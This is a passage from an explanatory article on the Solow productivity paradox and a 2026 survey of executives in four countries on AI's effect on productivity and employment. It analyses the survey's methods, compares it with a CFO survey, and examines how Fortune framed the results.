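# The Solow productivity paradox and the 2026 NBER survey of executives on AI

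## Solow's 1987 remark and what productivity statistics measure

In February 2026, *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) presented a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About nine in ten reported seeing no effect of AI on employment or productivity at their own firms over the previous three years. On 17 February, a *Fortune* article, *Thousands of CEOs just admitted AI had no impact on employment* (Rogelberg, 2026), compared that result with a 1987 remark by the economist Robert Solow: "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Economists call it the Solow paradox when a technology spreads visibly while measured productivity grows slowly.

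### The review in the *New York Times*

Solow wrote the sentence in *We'd Better Watch Out*, a book review published in the *New York Times Book Review* on 12 July 1987. He was a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and received the Nobel prize in economics later that year. The book, *Manufacturing Matters: The Myth of the Post-Industrial Economy*, was mainly about factories and trade. It was written by Stephen S. Cohen and John Zysman, who ran a research group on the international economy at Berkeley. Bhagwati (1989), in a review also headed *Manufacturing Matters*, described the two as political scientists "worried sick" about the supposed loss of American industry.

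Solow accepted their main claim that the United States could never sell enough services abroad to pay for the manufactured goods it imported, and so would go on making goods one way or another. He found little comfort in this, because any country can balance its trade by letting its currency and real wages fall. It was harder to compete with Japan, South Korea and West Germany while still paying high wages. To do that, American firms had to catch up in productivity, quality and design.

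Solow objected to how Cohen and Zysman explained what had gone wrong. He complained of war stories and of truisms presented as hypotheses. Cohen and Zysman believed that "programmable automation", meaning computer-controlled production equipment, was a revolution in manufacturing that American industry had failed to exploit. They then wrote that they did not need to show any break in past patterns of productivity growth, since the outcome would depend on how effectively firms used the machines. Solow called this a cop-out and took it as a sign of an embarrassment they shared with everyone else. What people felt to be a technological revolution had been accompanied "everywhere, including Japan", by "a slowing-down of productivity growth". His famous sentence follows, and he then turns to skilled factory work and the education of engineers.

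Quoting only the last sentence leaves out Solow's mention of Japan, which matters to the argument. Cohen and Zysman described an American failure. If American managers' poor use of the new machines were the only cause, productivity growth should have picked up in Japan, which used them well, but it had slowed there too.

Solow was therefore comparing the growth of whole economies before and after computers spread. He gave no figures, proposed no theory, and did not say that computers were useless to the firms that bought them. Elsewhere in the review he admitted that he did not know exactly what had let Japan and West Germany overtake American industry. The executives surveyed in 2026 answered a narrower question about their own firms.

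### How the remark became a paradox

Paul David, an economic historian at Stanford and Oxford, called the remark "offhand" in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (2000). He recalled that economists began "almost overnight" to treat it as the leading puzzle of the late twentieth century. David had helped to bring that about with his essay *Computer and Dynamo* (1989), whose subtitle included the words "modern productivity paradox".

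The phrase "productivity paradox" was already in use when Erik Brynjolfsson, then at MIT, published *The Productivity Paradox of Information Technology* (1993), where he wrote of the paradox "as it has become known". Popular accounts often wrongly credit him with the name, though his survey of the research did much to spread it. Later papers also made mistakes about the wording and source of Solow's remark. Brynjolfsson misquoted Solow as having written that "we see computers everywhere except in the productivity statistics", and David's footnote in 2000 wrongly placed the review in the *New York Review of Books*. *Return of the Solow Paradox?* (Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues, 2014) quoted the remark correctly, including the clause about Japan.

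David's essay also described the computer and the electric dynamo as two "general purpose engines", an idea that appears in most later writing on the subject. Economists now use the term general purpose technology for one that firms use across most of the economy, that keeps improving, and that prompts further inventions. Because such a technology needs new plant, new skills and new forms of organisation, David expected the gains from computers to come late, as they had with electricity.

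*The Solow Productivity Paradox* (Triplett, 1998) separates two questions that people tend to conflate. The first is why output does not grow faster as firms invest more in computers. The second is whether computers will reverse the productivity slowdown that began around 1973. Jack Triplett, who had been chief economist of the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the US national accounts, thought Solow's remark resonated because of the second question. He quotes the economist Zvi Griliches, who objected to linking the slowdown to computers at all. Griliches called it "a problem, but not a computer problem" and suggested that its causes might lie in what was happening to science and inventiveness. If Griliches was right, computers could have been delivering all that anyone hoped while something else held down overall productivity growth.

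### Labour productivity and total factor productivity

Productivity is output divided by input, and its two standard measures include different inputs. Labour productivity is output per hour worked, or per worker when data on hours are unavailable. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per unit of all inputs combined. Older sources, including Triplett, call it multifactor productivity.

Suppose a workshop makes 100 chairs a week with 100 hours of labour. Wages come to $2,000 a week, and the tools cost $500 in wear and financing. The owner then buys machines that raise the weekly cost of equipment to $3,000. Hours stay at 100 and output rises to 200 chairs. Labour productivity has doubled, from one chair an hour to two. Total inputs have also doubled, from $2,500 to $5,000, so the workshop still gets four chairs from every $100 of inputs and its TFP has not changed. If the owner now rearranges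 the shop floor and the same people and machines make 240 chairs, TFP rises by 20%.

The second kind of gain is hard to observe directly. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *What's the difference between Labor Productivity and Total Factor Productivity?*, mentions talented management, better scheduling and more effective training as possible sources. Statisticians find TFP by subtraction. They take the growth of output, deduct the growth of each input weighted by its share of costs, and assign whatever remains to TFP:

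TFP growth = output growth − (capital's share × capital growth) − (labour's share × labour growth)

The method goes back to a 1957 paper by Solow, and many economists call the remainder the Solow residual. The method assumes that markets are competitive and that doubling every input doubles output, which is only roughly true of real economies. The remainder also includes everything the statisticians failed to measure. Griliches (1998), in *Productivity, R&D, and the Data Constraint*, recalled that the economists who first discovered its size were embarrassed by it, and that one of them, Moses Abramovitz, called it "a measure of our ignorance".

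Rearranging the equation relates the two measures. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' handbook chapter *Office of Productivity and Technology*, labour productivity growth is approximately TFP growth, plus capital's share times the growth of capital per hour, plus a term for changes in the skills and experience of the workforce. For example, if capital's share is one third, capital per hour grows by 3% a year, TFP grows by 1%, and the workforce's skills and experience don't change, labour productivity grows by 2%. Half of that growth comes from the increase in capital per hour and half from TFP.

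### Why growth rates matter more than levels

Solow complained that productivity growth had slowed. US productivity was still rising in 1987, but more slowly than before. Triplett gives a US growth rate for output per hour of 2.9% a year from 1948 to 1973 and 1.1% a year after 1973. Output per hour doubles in about 24 years at the earlier rate and about 63 years at the later one.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity Measures* defines labour productivity as an index of real output divided by an index of hours worked. An index has an arbitrary starting value, so only its change from year to year is meaningful.

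A real benefit can also be too small to detect in growth rates. Brynjolfsson gave a hypothetical example. The stock of information technology in the United States was then equal to about 10% of annual output. If it earned a 20% return, output would be about 2% higher than without it, which is a large sum. But the country had built up that stock over some 30 years, so by his reckoning the gain came to 0.06% a year. Nobody could detect that in national figures that were also affected by oil prices, recessions and much else. The same arithmetic applies to any technology that raises the level of output once and by a modest amount.

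### From sales to real output

To measure an economy's output, statisticians first add up what firms sell and subtract what firms buy from one another, so that they do not count flour again in the price of bread. The result is value added. They then divide value added by a price index to get real output, the quantity of goods and services. If value added rises by 5% and prices by 3%, real output has grown by about 2%. An error of one percentage point in measured inflation therefore causes an error of about one percentage point in output growth, and so in productivity growth.

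The method does not work for some parts of the economy. Statisticians estimate the output of government, households and nonprofit institutions mainly from what their workers earn. Measured output therefore rises and falls with labour input, and measured productivity grows little or not at all, whatever the workers achieve. For this reason, the Bureau of Labor Statistics excludes these activities from its main series.

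Elsewhere, the difficulty is accounting for changes in quality. Suppose a manufacturer sells a computer for $2,000, and next year sells one that does twice the work for the same price. Statisticians who compare only the price tags will record no change in price and no growth in output per machine, even though, adjusted for quality, the price of computing has halved and real output per machine has doubled. The Bureau of Economic Analysis began making this adjustment for computers in 1985, using a hedonic price index. Its staff compared the prices of many models to estimate what buyers pay for speed and memory, then used those estimates to separate improvements in quality from changes in price. Griliches considered this a major advance, but noted that no other high-tech product had received the same treatment.

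Output was harder to measure in the industries that bought computers. Brynjolfsson gives the example of a clothing manufacturer that uses cheap information processing to offer shirts in more colours and sizes. Customers value the choice, but short production runs raise the cost of each shirt, and statisticians are likely to count the higher price as inflation. Cash machines let bank customers withdraw money at midnight, a convenience that no official series counted. They also led customers to write fewer cheques, which could make a bank look less productive if statisticians measured its output by the number of transactions.

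Griliches noted that more than 70% of private computer investment in the United States had gone into trade, finance, insurance, real estate and other services, where output is hardest to measure. He thought this largely explained why the gains did not show up in the statistics. Brynjolfsson cites work by Martin Baily and Robert Gordon in which correcting for measurement errors added 2.3% a year to productivity in finance, insurance and real estate between 1973 and 1987.

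Triplett agreed that the errors probably ran in the right direction to explain the slowdown, but doubted that they were big enough. Measurement was already bad before 1973, so it could have produced a slowdown only if it had got worse or if badly measured industries had come to make up a much larger share of the economy. He saw little evidence that measurement had got worse, and services' share had not grown enough to account for the fall. Any such change would also have been gradual, whereas the slowdown was abrupt. Better measurement does not always reveal hidden gains, either. Allen Berger and Loretta Mester used an alternative measure of bank output and found that TFP in banking had fallen over a period in which the official figures showed labour productivity rising sharply.

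Brynjolfsson, by contrast, thought that measurement problems might account for most of the gap between what people expected of computers and what the studies found. The two positions overlap, since Triplett also accepted that bad measurement might be hiding part of what computers contributed. He denied only that it explained the slowdown, and his argument from timing is hard to rebut.

### Which measure Solow meant

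Solow wrote only "productivity", and nothing in his review settles which measure he meant. Triplett believed that he must have meant TFP, and reported that David had read him the same way. That reading is natural enough, since Solow had devised the standard method of calculating TFP, but the evidence is circumstantial. He was writing for newspaper readers about a book on industrial competitiveness, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics had begun to measure TFP only in 1983, about four decades after it started measuring labour productivity.

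Labour productivity and total factor productivity (TFP) both slowed after 1973, so Solow's remark was true of either, but which one he meant affects which explanations work. Buying computers gives workers more capital, which should by itself raise output per hour. If Solow meant labour productivity, an economist can reply that computers were still too small a part of the capital stock to make much difference. That reply does not work for TFP, because once statisticians count new machines at their full quality, buying more of them raises measured input along with output and leaves TFP unchanged. TFP rises only if firms get something beyond what the machines cost, for instance by reorganising work around them. Yotzov and colleagues asked executives about sales per employee, which is closer to labour productivity than to TFP.

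## What the executives were asked and what they answered

Yotzov and colleagues asked executives how "the adoption of artificial intelligence technologies" had affected "the volume of sales per employee in your business over the past three ...". Executives could choose from five answers: a large positive effect (raising sales per employee by more than 5%), a small positive effect (less than 5%), no impact, a small negative effect, or a large negative effect, with the same dividing line at 5%. A parallel question asked about the number of employees, and both questions had a second part about the next three years.

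The executives answered between November 2025 and January 2026, so "the past three years" began around when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Answers about "volume" should exclude price changes, but how many executives excluded them is unknown.

### The four panels

Yotzov and colleagues put these questions to four panels of executives that already existed:

- The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, a regional arm of the US central bank, has run the Survey of Business Uncertainty since 2014. About 1,100 American firms answered the AI questions in November 2025.
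- The Bank of England has run the Decision Maker Panel since 2016. It covers British firms with ten or more employees, and about 2,000 answered between November 2025 and January 2026.
- The Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, started its Online Panel of Firms in 2020. About 2,700 firms answered in January 2026.
- Macquarie University in Sydney started the Business Outlook Scenarios Survey in 2024. It collected answers from 602 Australian firms in the first eight days of December 2025.

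These rounded counts add up to somewhat more than the "nearly 6,000" in the paper's abstract.

The panels' main advantage over commercial surveys is how they recruit respondents. Anyone can claim to be a chief executive in a paid online questionnaire, and Yotzov and colleagues cite research in which up to 80% of respondents in such samples were impostors. The American and British teams telephone a firm and confirm the person's identity and job before moving them to an online panel. They don't pay the executives, who take part partly to stay on good terms with the central bank. The Bundesbank (2026) draws its panel at random, by industry, region and size, from roughly a million German firms. Macquarie relies on data checks to catch false answers. About 70% of the American respondents are chief executives, finance chiefs or other senior managers, as are 87% of the Australians and over 90% of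 the British and Germans.

For the American, British and German panels, the researchers weight each firm by its number of employees, so a company with 1,000 staff counts ten times as much as one with 100. The headline result of "nine in ten firms" is therefore closer to "firms that employ nine in ten workers". They leave the Australian answers unweighted. For the combined figure, they average the four national results, weighting each country by how many of its firms responded. Germany therefore makes up about 42% of the combined figure and the United States about 17%, although the United States has more than 60% of the four countries' workers.

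In the first of two checks on the panels' quality, Yotzov and colleagues compare ten years of sales and employment growth in the American and British panels with the national figures. The two move together through the pandemic and the recovery. But the researchers had already adjusted the panel data to have the same average and variability as the national figures. The comparison can therefore show that the panels track the economy's ups and downs, but not that they get its average growth right.

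The other check compares executives' forecasts for their own firms with what happened a year later. Firms that forecast 10 percentage points more sales growth than others recorded about 5 points more. The paper calls such forecasts accurate. They are informative, but this gap means that executives who expected unusually fast or slow growth tended to make forecasts that were too extreme.

Both checks leave out the German and Australian panels, which supplied about half the responses. They also concern things that a firm's accounts record. Accounts don't show how much of a change in sales was due to AI, so nobody can check the answers to the AI questions this way.

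### Results by country

| | US | UK | Germany | Australia | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI | 78% | 71% | 65% | 59% | 69% |
| No past effect on sales per employee | 91% | 89% | 91% | 79% | 89% |
| No past effect on employment | 89% | 89% | 95% | 81% | over 90% |
| Average past effect on sales per employee | +0.24% | +0.29% | +0.24% | +0.49% | +0.29% |
| Average past effect on employment | −0.09% | −0.14% | +0.07% | +0.32% | 0.00% |
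| Average expected effect on sales per employee | +2.25% | +1.86% | +0.87% | +0.92% | +1.44% |
| Average expected effect on employment | −1.19% | −1.36% | −0.06% | +0.05% | −0.68% |

The past and expected effects in the table are totals over three years. In the abstract of their first version, Yotzov and colleagues gave the share reporting no impact as "over 80%". They changed this to nine in ten in the revised abstract, but the underlying results did not change, and the 89% for productivity appears in both versions.

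Among firms that reported an effect on productivity, more reported gains than losses in all four countries. Australia had the lowest share of firms using AI but the highest share reporting an effect. It also had the smallest and newest panel and the only unweighted results, so the difference may come from the sample.

Executives expect AI to have a much larger effect over the next three years than it had over the last three. A quarter of firms expect a small gain in productivity and 12% expect a large one. Still, 60% expect no impact on productivity and 63% expect none on employment, so the rise in the average comes from a large minority of firms. In Britain, Yotzov and colleagues asked some of the firms that expected to shrink their workforces how they would do so. About two-thirds of the expected reduction was to come from hiring fewer people rather than from existing staff leaving.

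The paper applies the 0.7% fall in employment to the roughly 250 million workers in the four countries, which gives about 1.75 million fewer jobs. But the 0.7% is an average weighted by number of responses, so it gives a large weight to German firms, which expect almost no change, and a small weight to American firms, which expect a fall of 1.2%. Applying each country's own figure to its own workforce gives a loss of about 2.4 million jobs. The same correction raises the expected productivity gain from 1.4% to about 1.9%. It hardly changes the past gain, which is similar in the three larger countries.

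The executives also reported how much they used AI themselves. In a typical working week, 28% did not use it at all, 41% used it for up to an hour, 24% for one to five hours and 7% for more than five. Yotzov and colleagues estimate an average of 1.5 hours, or about 4% of a 40-hour week. They treat this as a useful sign of how far AI has spread, since senior people can tell others to use it. But it's a weak measure of how much a firm uses AI, because a finance chief who never uses a chatbot may still run a department that depends on one.

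American employees gave different answers. In December 2025 the researchers put the same questions to about 3,000 people in a separate survey of US residents aged 20 to 64. These employees used AI for about 1.8 hours a week, about as much as the executives. They thought AI had already raised their employers' productivity by about 0.5%, twice the American executives' figure, and expected a further 0.9% over the next three years. They also expected AI to raise employment at their employers by 0.5%. The abstract compares this with the 0.7% cut that executives in all four countries expect, but it is fairer to compare it with the 1.2% cut that American executives expect, which makes the gap wider. The executives are surely better informed about hiring, since they make the decisions, but it is less obvious which group knows better whether AI speeds up the work.

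### How five answers become an average

Executives ticked boxes rather than giving percentages, so Yotzov and colleagues assign each answer a value. A small effect counts as 2.5%, a large one as 7.5%, and no impact as zero, with minus signs for negative effects. For expected productivity, the 25% of firms that foresee a small gain contribute 0.25 × 2.5 = 0.63%, and the 12% that foresee a large one contribute 0.12 × 7.5 = 0.90%, for a total of 1.53%. About 3% of firms expect a loss. If they all expect a small one, the total falls by about 0.08% to 1.45%, close to the published 1.44%.

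The result depends on the value assigned to each answer. An executive who expects AI to raise sales per employee by 30% ticks the same box as one who expects 6%, and both count as 7.5%. If the typical large gain were 10%, the expected average would rise to about 1.7%. If the typical small gain were 1% rather than 2.5%, the average would fall to about 1.1%. These changes are modest, and with any reasonable choice of values, executives expect a gain over the next three years several times larger than the one they saw in the last three.

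The average past effect of 0.29% comes entirely from the 11% of firms that reported any effect. Those firms averaged about 2.6%, roughly the value of the "small positive" box. So the typical firm that reported an effect had a small gain, and the overall average is low mainly because so few firms reported any effect.

Economists usually discuss productivity in annual rates. The 0.29% gain that executives attribute to AI over the past three years comes to about 0.1 percentage points of growth a year, and the 1.4% they expect over the next three comes to about 0.5. The American forecast of 2.25% comes to 0.75 points a year. The slowdown that Solow had in mind took about 1.8 points a year off the growth of American output per hour. The past gain that executives report is about a twentieth of that, close to the 0.06% a year in Brynjolfsson's example of a real gain from computers that no national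 statistic could have detected. The expected gain is more than a quarter of the slowdown, which would be noticeable if it arrived and nothing else changed.

Dividing by three assumes the gains came evenly, and they probably did not. In the British panel, the share of firms using AI rose from 61% to 71% between spring 2025 and the following winter. If most of the past effect came in 2025, the annual rate at the end of the period was closer to 0.3 points than to 0.1.

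### Firms that do not use AI

About 31% of the firms used no AI, and they seem to be counted among the nine in ten that said AI had made no difference to their sales per employee. A firm without AI would naturally give that answer. Yotzov and colleagues report their results as shares of all firms, and their statistical analyses of British firms use the same 2,793 firms to study both who uses AI and what effects firms expect.

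If every firm that doesn't use AI reported no effect, then the 11% of firms that did report an effect on productivity all belong to the 69% that use AI. That means 16% of users reported an effect and 84% reported none. The same calculation puts the share of users with no effect at about 88% in the United States, 86% in Germany, 85% in Britain and 64% in Australia. Leaving out the non-users therefore lowers the overall share with no effect from 89% to 84%, still a large majority. The average past gain rises from 0.29% across all firms to about 0.42% among users. On the same assumption, about 87% of users across the four countries saw no effect on employment. A British Chambers of Commerce survey that asked users directly found a higher share. In that survey, 95% of the small and medium-sized firms that used AI reported no impact on the size of their workforce over the year, according to Print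 in the Channel's *Almost all UK SMEs using AI say Job Roles Remained Unchanged*.

Deciding who counts as a user is a harder problem. The executives picked from a list that included text generation with large language models, visual content creation, data processing and image processing with machine learning, robotics, and autonomous vehicles, and picking one item was enough to count as a user. The 69% of firms counted as users would therefore include both a factory with robots and a law firm whose receptionist drafts letters with a chatbot. Text generation was the most common item, used by 41% of firms. If only those firms counted as users, and if all the reported effects came from them, the share of users with no effect would drop to about 73%.

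Other surveys give very different figures for the use of AI. In the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, 18% of businesses used it in December 2025. The consultancy McKinsey put the figure for organisations at 88% in 2025. Yotzov and colleagues attribute the differences to who answered each survey. McKinsey paid people to fill in an internet survey, and it is unclear how many were really executives. The people who complete the Census Bureau's form are typically not executives and may not know what the rest of the firm is doing.

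Firm size also explains part of the gap. Small firms use AI less, and the Census Bureau's headline figure counts every business equally. In February 2024 that figure was 5%, but 9% when weighted by employment. German figures show a similar pattern. KfW Research (2026), part of the German state development bank, found that 20% of small and medium-sized firms had used AI between 2022 and 2024. AIDAQ's *Digitalisation of the Economy* reports 41% for companies with 20 or more employees, up from 17% a year earlier. The Bundesbank panel's employment-weighted figure for January 2026 was 65%. The dates and questions differ too, so these three figures are not evidence of a trend.

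All of these surveys count firms that use AI at all, which is a poor measure of how much they use it. In British finance and insurance, 86% of firms used AI and the average past productivity gain was 0.3%. British hotels and restaurants had the lowest share of users, 58%, and a slightly larger average gain of 0.4%. The number of firms in each industry is small, but the comparison gives no sign that wide adoption alone brings large gains. Cyprus Mail's *Firms boost AI use but skills shortages hold back progress* (2026) describes a study of euro area firms. Those that made significant use of AI expected faster growth in turnover, but the study found no overall statistically significant difference in productivity.

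### What an executive can and cannot judge

Unlike statisticians, senior executives know whether their company bought an AI system, whether it worked, and whether anyone lost a job because of it. Their answers on employment are probably the most reliable part of the survey, since executives themselves decide whether to cut or freeze posts because of AI.

The effect on productivity is harder to judge, because an executive has to estimate what the firm's sales per employee would have been if it had never adopted AI. Sales per employee can move by several percent in a year because a large customer left or a new product sold well. An effect of 1% is hard to distinguish from such changes, so an executive would naturally answer "no impact".

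The smallest gain on offer runs from just above zero to 5%, so an executive who suspects a gain of half a percent might reasonably choose "no impact". If all of the 89% who gave that answer had gained 0.5% without noticing, the average past effect would be about 0.7%, more than twice the published figure. The survey can't confirm or rule out this possibility.

Some statistical studies, which don't rely on executives' judgement, find larger productivity gains. *AI adoption, productivity and employment* matched survey answers to the accounts of more than 12,000 firms in the European Union and the United States. Because firms that adopt AI are often better run to begin with, it estimated each European firm's exposure to AI from the adoption rates of similar American firms. It concluded that adoption raises labour productivity by 4%, almost ten times the roughly 0.4% that executives' answers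 imply for the average user. The executives may be overlooking gains that are spread thinly through the business, or the 4% estimate may include the effects of other advantages in the industries that adopted AI early. Selection is also a problem in the executive survey, where the more productive, larger and better-paying British firms were more likely to use AI.

Even accurate answers about each firm would not add up to a national figure, because the panels cover only firms that already exist. National statistics also include new firms, such as any founded to do with AI what older companies do without it. Yotzov and colleagues acknowledge this limitation for their employment forecast and note that Americans have been starting businesses at a much higher rate since 2021 than before the pandemic.

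Averaging the executives' answers can also misstate the overall effect of AI, because firms affect one another. If a travel agency uses AI to win customers from a rival, its director reports a gain. The rival's director may put the lost sales down to a bad season and answer "no impact". The average of the two answers is positive, although together the firms sold no more than before. The average can also understate the gain when competition forces firms to pass their savings on to customers, because the customers benefit and the firms may see little.

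Sales also differ from the value added in national statistics. If a company spends an extra $1 million on AI subscriptions and sells an extra $1 million of goods as a result, its sales per employee rise but its value added does not change.

### A second survey with larger gains

Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), another group of American economists, asked similar questions at almost the same time and got larger estimates of AI's effect on productivity. For *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, they surveyed nearly 750 executives, most of them chief financial officers (CFOs). Of the executives, 603 belong to the CFO Survey, a quarterly panel that Duke University runs with the Federal Reserve Banks of Richmond and Atlanta. The others came from a financial executives' association, companies linked to the Nasdaq exchange, and Duke's alumni. On average, the CFOs reported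 that AI had raised output per worker by 1.8% in 2025 alone and expected a gain of 3.0% in 2026. By comparison, American executives in the four-country survey put the gain at 0.24% over three years.

The kind of firm in the sample does not explain the difference. When Baslandze and colleagues reweighted the CFOs' answers to match the size and industry of American firms, the gain for 2025 went from 1.8% to 1.7%. The answer scale does not seem to explain it either. The CFOs had seven options, with "little to no change" in the middle and a rise of 1 to 5% just above it. The middle option is wider than "no impact", so it should have drawn more people. Yet at least a quarter of the CFOs reported a gain of 1% or more, while only 9% of the American executives in the other survey reported any effect, good or bad.

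The wording matters more. The CFOs gave their view of output per worker, and separately of what AI had done to revenue and to employment. Baslandze and colleagues used the last two answers to calculate a second measure of productivity:

implied productivity gain = AI's effect on revenue − AI's effect on employment

A firm whose revenue rose by 3% because of AI, with no change in staff, has an implied gain of 3%. The average implied gain for 2025 was 0.6%, a third of what the same people had reported directly, and at least three-quarters of the firms had none. These results are much closer to those of the executive survey. The implied gain is also closer to what that survey measured, because revenue per worker is nearly the same as sales per employee.

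The drop occurs because sales per employee can rise only if sales go up or the number of employees goes down. More than 90% of the executives in the four countries said that AI had not changed their headcount, so at those firms AI could raise the measure only by increasing sales. If an accounts department starts closing the books in three days instead of five, a CFO would rightly call that a gain in productivity. But the company's sales per employee will stay the same unless it then sells more or employs fewer accountants.

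Baslandze and colleagues think the revenue will come later. They note that the 1.8% gain CFOs reported for 2025 matches the implied gain they expect for 2026. The gap, which the researchers compare to Solow's paradox, would then reflect a delay of about a year and quality improvements that customers have not yet paid for. The match is suggestive, but the 2026 figure is a forecast. CFOs who overrate what AI has done for their staff and are equally hopeful about next year's sales would give the same answers. Actual 2026 revenue can at least partly distinguish the two explanations.

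The surveys still differ, since an implied gain of 0.6% in one year is more than twice the 0.24% that American executives reported for three years. The CFOs answered a long list of questions about AI, on topics such as product quality and the speed of decisions, which may have reminded them of small benefits. People who find AI useful may also have been more likely to fill in the questionnaire, and reweighting by size and industry would not correct for that. How the researchers handle unsure and blank answers may also matter a little. According to the Richmond Fed's *AI Survey Codebook*, they exclude anyone who answered "unsure" and count a blank as zero if the firm had not invested in AI. If most of the unsure CFOs had seen no gain, excluding them raises the average.

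The CFO survey also recorded what firms spent on AI, which the four-country survey did not. In 2025, 59% of the firms invested in AI. The median firm had 118 employees, and the median spending on AI was $2,000. For 2026, the CFOs planned a median of $35,000. The mean was $8.3 million, because a few very large companies spend far more than the rest. For a firm of about a hundred people, $2,000 buys a few subscriptions, which are unlikely to have visibly changed its sales per employee.

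Baslandze and colleagues divided the implied gains into a part due to more capital per worker and a remainder, using the same subtraction that statisticians use to find TFP. Extra capital accounted for about 15%. How firms pay for AI affects this split, since most rent it by subscription, which accountants record as a running cost rather than as capital. The remaining 85% is a looser measure than TFP in the national statistics. It is calculated from revenue, so a firm that used AI to justify higher prices would show the same gain as one that used it to produce more.

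The two surveys produced broadly similar forecasts for jobs. The CFOs expect AI to reduce total employment by less than 0.4% in 2026. Companies with 500 or more employees expect to cut about 0.7% of their staff, while smaller ones expect to increase theirs slightly.

### Later waves

Yotzov and colleagues plan to repeat the survey twice a year from 2026. In June 2026 they said that the next wave would run from May to July and add Canada, Mexico, South Africa and South Korea. The questionnaire that the Bundesbank (2026) published for April, May and June has no questions about AI, so the German part of that wave could only run in July.

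Only Britain has an earlier wave to compare with, because the Bank of England first asked about AI between February and April 2025. Over the next nine months or so, the share of British executives who never used AI at work fell from 45% to 25%, and average use rose from 0.9 to 1.4 hours a week. The productivity gain they expected at their firms over three years rose from 1.5% to 1.9%, and the expected fall in employment grew from 0.8% to 1.4%. They raised these forecasts while nine in ten reported no effect so far.

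Researchers will be able to check those expectations against later surveys, because each one covers the previous three years. If productivity rises evenly and by as much as the executives in the four countries forecast, the average past effect should rise from 0.3% to about 0.7% by the end of 2026 and 1.4% by the end of 2028. If it is still near 0.3% at the end of 2026, either the gains have been delayed or the executives expected too much.

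## How Fortune and others joined the survey to Solow's remark

Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, compared AI with computers while writing about national statistics and company earnings. Sasha Rogelberg, a reporter at *Fortune*, then combined his comparison with the survey in an article. Neither the February version nor the March revision of the survey paper by Yotzov and colleagues makes the comparison or mentions Solow.

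### Slok's note

Slok made the comparison in *Waiting for the AI J-Curve*, a short note from Apollo. He quoted Solow and wrote that "AI is everywhere except in the incoming macroeconomic data". He saw no sign of it in employment, productivity or inflation. He also saw none in the profit margins or expected earnings of large American companies, excluding the seven technology giants known as the Magnificent Seven. He gave no figures for these, but he included a table of academic studies, which he called inconclusive. The text of the note does not mention the survey of executives.

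Slok's claim differs slightly from Solow's. Solow complained that productivity growth had slowed. Slok wrote only that AI had no visible effect in the data, which could be true even if productivity were growing fast for another reason.

The "J-curve" of the title is the idea that the gains from a new technology come only after a period when the effort yields little. Slok wrote that there might be such an effect for AI, then added, "Maybe not." He concluded, after three years of ChatGPT and no sign of AI in the data, that AI would probably help workers in some industries rather than replace them in all.

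*AI is everywhere except in the data* (Ma, 2026), which *Fortune* published on the evening of Saturday 14 February 2026, reported that Slok had written the note that day. The magazine had carried the comparison with Solow three days before Rogelberg's article, but without the survey. Ma also reported that the government had just cut its estimate of the jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, while the economy had gone on growing at a healthy pace. This fits badly with Slok's claim, because productivity should rise sharply if output rises and the number of workers hardly does. The next day *Fortune* published the opposite view in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026), which reported that Brynjolfsson thought the gains had started to arrive.

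### Rogelberg's argument

Rogelberg starts with the microchips of the 1960s, which companies and economists expected to bring a surge in productivity. Instead, productivity growth slowed after 1973, and Rogelberg gives the same figures as Triplett. Rogelberg adds that computers sometimes produced too much information, in detailed reports that filled reams of paper, and then quotes Solow's sentence. This account makes computers look responsible for the slowdown, a link Griliches had objected to.

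The article then turns to the present and claims that new data on executives "shows history is repeating itself". Rogelberg cites a *Financial Times* analysis of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, as evidence that AI is everywhere. Between September 2024 and 2025, 374 of the companies mentioned AI on their earnings calls, and most described its use as entirely positive. Rogelberg contrasts this with the survey, in which nearly 90% of firms reported no impact.

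Rogelberg contrasts what companies tell investors with what executives tell central banks, using the survey where Solow used national statistics. The contrast is useful because companies have good reason to sound confident in front of investors. But the S&P 500 consists of very large companies, while the British panel includes firms with as few as ten employees.

Rogelberg reports the executives' forecasts straight after their answers about the past. The phrase that employees "saw a 0.5% increase in employment" is misleading because that figure is also a forecast.

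Under the next heading, "Solow strikes back", Rogelberg recalls a 2023 experiment in which AI improved workers' performance by nearly 40%, notes that companies invested more than $250 billion in AI in 2024, and asks when the money will produce a return. Rogelberg uses Slok's sentence as the evidence that it has not yet done so, then looks for reasons in a survey of nearly 14,000 workers in 19 countries by the staffing company ManpowerGroup. The survey found that regular use of AI rose by 13% in 2025 while confidence in its usefulness fell by 18%. That could help to explain why people use AI without much benefit, but the survey did not measure how much they produced.

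The article contains little evidence that gains are missing from national statistics. Rogelberg cites two recent estimates of American productivity growth, and both are favourable. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis found a total of 1.9% extra growth since ChatGPT appeared, and Brynjolfsson put growth in 2025 at 2.7%. The opposing evidence consists of Slok's statement, which came without numbers, and the economist Daron Acemoglu's forecast of a 0.5% gain over ten years, which cannot show that gains are missing now.

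Rogelberg warns that the pattern could reverse, as it did when computers eventually brought a "1.5% increase in productivity growth" (presumably 1.5 percentage points) from 1995 to 2005. Brynjolfsson thought a similar turn might already have begun. Mohamed El-Erian, the former head of the bond investor Pimco, saw output and employment diverging, as they had with office automation in the 1990s.

Rogelberg then writes that Slok "similarly" saw a possible J-curve, in which an initial slowdown gives way to an "exponential surge". Slok doesn't mention an exponential surge in his note, and Rogelberg leaves out Slok's "Maybe not". This makes Slok seem to lean towards the optimists, though he had taken no side.

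Near the end, Rogelberg reports Slok's point that competition is pushing the price of AI towards zero, whereas the innovators of the computer age could charge monopoly prices. Rogelberg doesn't reconcile the article's conclusion that AI's path has "already diverged" from that of computers with its opening, which presents history as repeating itself.

### The headline and the paper

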